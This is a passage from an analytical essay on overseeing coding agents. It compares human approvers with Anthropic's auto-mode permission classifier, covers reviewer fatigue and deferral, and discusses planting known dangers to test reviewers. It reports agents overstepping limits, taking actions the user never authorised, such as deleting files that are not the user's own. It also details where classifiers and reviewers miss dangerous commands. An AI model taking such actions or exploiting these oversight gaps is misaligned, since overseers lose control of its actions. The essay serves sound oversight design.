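If either the testers or the classifier could veto a command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but just 5% of those it missed, so they were least useful where the classifier failed. If the testers could have overruled every block and had made the same decisions, they would have let 800 more dangerous commands through. Letting a person add a veto is therefore much safer than letting a hurried person cancel the classifier's.

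Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. As with ignored alarms, the cause could be fatigue or a learned expectation that the next prompt will be harmless too. The testers who saw the command late may also have differed from the start, since someone who approves everything quickly will probably reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Randomizing when each tester saw the dangerous command would largely rule out this explanation. Fatigue can't explain why the refusal rate was low even early in a session.

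The testers were not working in their own code and had little to lose, so 13.6% probably understates how careful people are with their own projects. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a programmer would need to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier may do less well on subtle overreach. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product.

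Its comparison of real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm could still be equally common in both modes if the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, mostly for minor problems.

Users also chose which mode to work in. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production systems, which customers depend on, and checks each action by hand. Anthropic counted damage to production systems as serious, so if many users do the same, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions simply because they include the riskiest work.

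None of these comparisons involved an opponent. Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research build artificial attacks, and improvements to the classifier reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%. No people reviewed the same attacks, so that result can't show whether people or the classifier would do better against someone trying to cause harm.

### When the user hasn't said what is allowed

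A classifier can't enforce a limit that the user never mentioned. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. An independent test suggests this weakness is serious.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 deliberately vague tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, but was entitled to delete only their own. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went too far (46%) and 19 of the 52 legitimate ones (37%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The classifier in OpenAI's Codex blocked 7% of the actions that went too far, and Qwen Code's blocked 20%.

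Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 bad actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Most people would have struggled to judge them from the same information. The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could touch, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again. The share of bad actions that Claude Code's classifier missed fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of good ones it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. (The 67% differs from 13 in 24 because the classifier doesn't always give the same answer twice.)

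The added sentence helped the agents too. When they repeated all the tasks with it, none attempted an action outside the stated limits. But using a more powerful model as the classifier did not reliably help.

These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits and get others wrong. Even so, the result suggests a sensible division of labour. The user has information the classifier lacks, and one careful statement at the start may convey it better than a hundred approvals later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* likewise recommends that agents confirm the goal and the limits before starting. Users reject many plans, which suggests they already take them seriously.

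### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many organisations let the classifier decide clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a person. In a version of this that researchers call "learning to defer", the system is trained to pass on the cases a person is likely to judge better.

A classifier's uncertainty alone is a poor reason to hand a case to a person. Suppose a classifier has a 60% chance of being right about a payment. Handing the case to an investigator who would read the same record and be right 55% of the time makes things worse, but handing it to someone who could settle it 95% of the time with a phone call helps a great deal. In the lie-detection experiment, human judgment didn't improve accuracy on uncertain cases. On the 180 statements where the classifier was least sure, it was right 62% of the time, people alone 53%, and people who could adjust its verdict 55% or 59%, depending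 on how far they could move it.

Deferring too many cases can also wear out the person who receives them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them risky enough to need a person's approval. In one version, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, then gets steadily worse:

share caught = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − 25), but never below 20%

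This reviewer's catch rate falls to half of the dangerous actions by the fiftieth review and to a fifth from the sixty-fifth onwards. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was less tired when judging the actions that mattered. In versions where the reviewer had a different capacity, the best share of actions to send was between 64% and 72%.

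Turan acknowledges that the best share is below 100% because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire. The simulation included no people and started with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangers even early on. Turan credits the main ideas to earlier systems, including FALCON, which models experts who tire, and DeCCaF, which accounts for how many cases each expert can handle.

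### Saving people for the decisions that matter

Claude Code returns control to the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks by chance. Three in a row would be almost impossible if false blocks were independent, but they aren't, because the classifier may repeat the same mistake when an agent keeps trying to do the same legitimate job. A handover therefore means that the agent is stuck, and either the agent or the classifier could be at fault. Anthropic hasn't published how often users then make the right decision, which may be hard for them because they haven't been following the work.

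Another approach is to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, based on how much damage they could do. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the robotics company Nuro built a tool that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Vorwerck reports that these users were satisfied, but gives no figures on what their reviews caught.

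Showing fewer prompts won't by itself make review careful, since the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The reviewer also needs time, a prompt that describes the consequences, and preferably some evidence the classifier didn't have. For example, before an agent deletes a customer database, a reviewer could check that a working backup exists. A second reviewer who sees only the same prompt may help little, judging by the pairs in Skitka's flight simulator.

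### Planting known dangers

An organisation can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting cases with known answers, as Anthropic did with its testers. Real dangers are too rare to serve as the test. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, someone who reviews 100 a day will see a dangerous one about every 100 working days. Planting one dangerous action a day would give 100 results in that time, enough to estimate the share the reviewer catches to within about ten percentage points.

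Planted cases might also keep people alert, but the experiment can't show whether this works because each of Anthropic's testers saw only one. One planted case a day may be too few. It would make 1% of the reviewer's cases dangerous, and at that rate people in the phishing study described earlier still missed threats more often than when threats were common. More frequent tests take more of the reviewer's time, and a reviewer who expects them may block a real danger without reporting it, assuming it was another test.

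The organisation can test reviewers and the classifier on the same planted cases to see which should have the final say on each kind of decision. If reviewers stop 95% of dangerous database commands and the classifier stops 80%, reviewers should have the final say on database commands, provided they don't refuse too many harmless ones. The answer may change when opponents change, because planted cases can only represent dangers somebody has already thought of.
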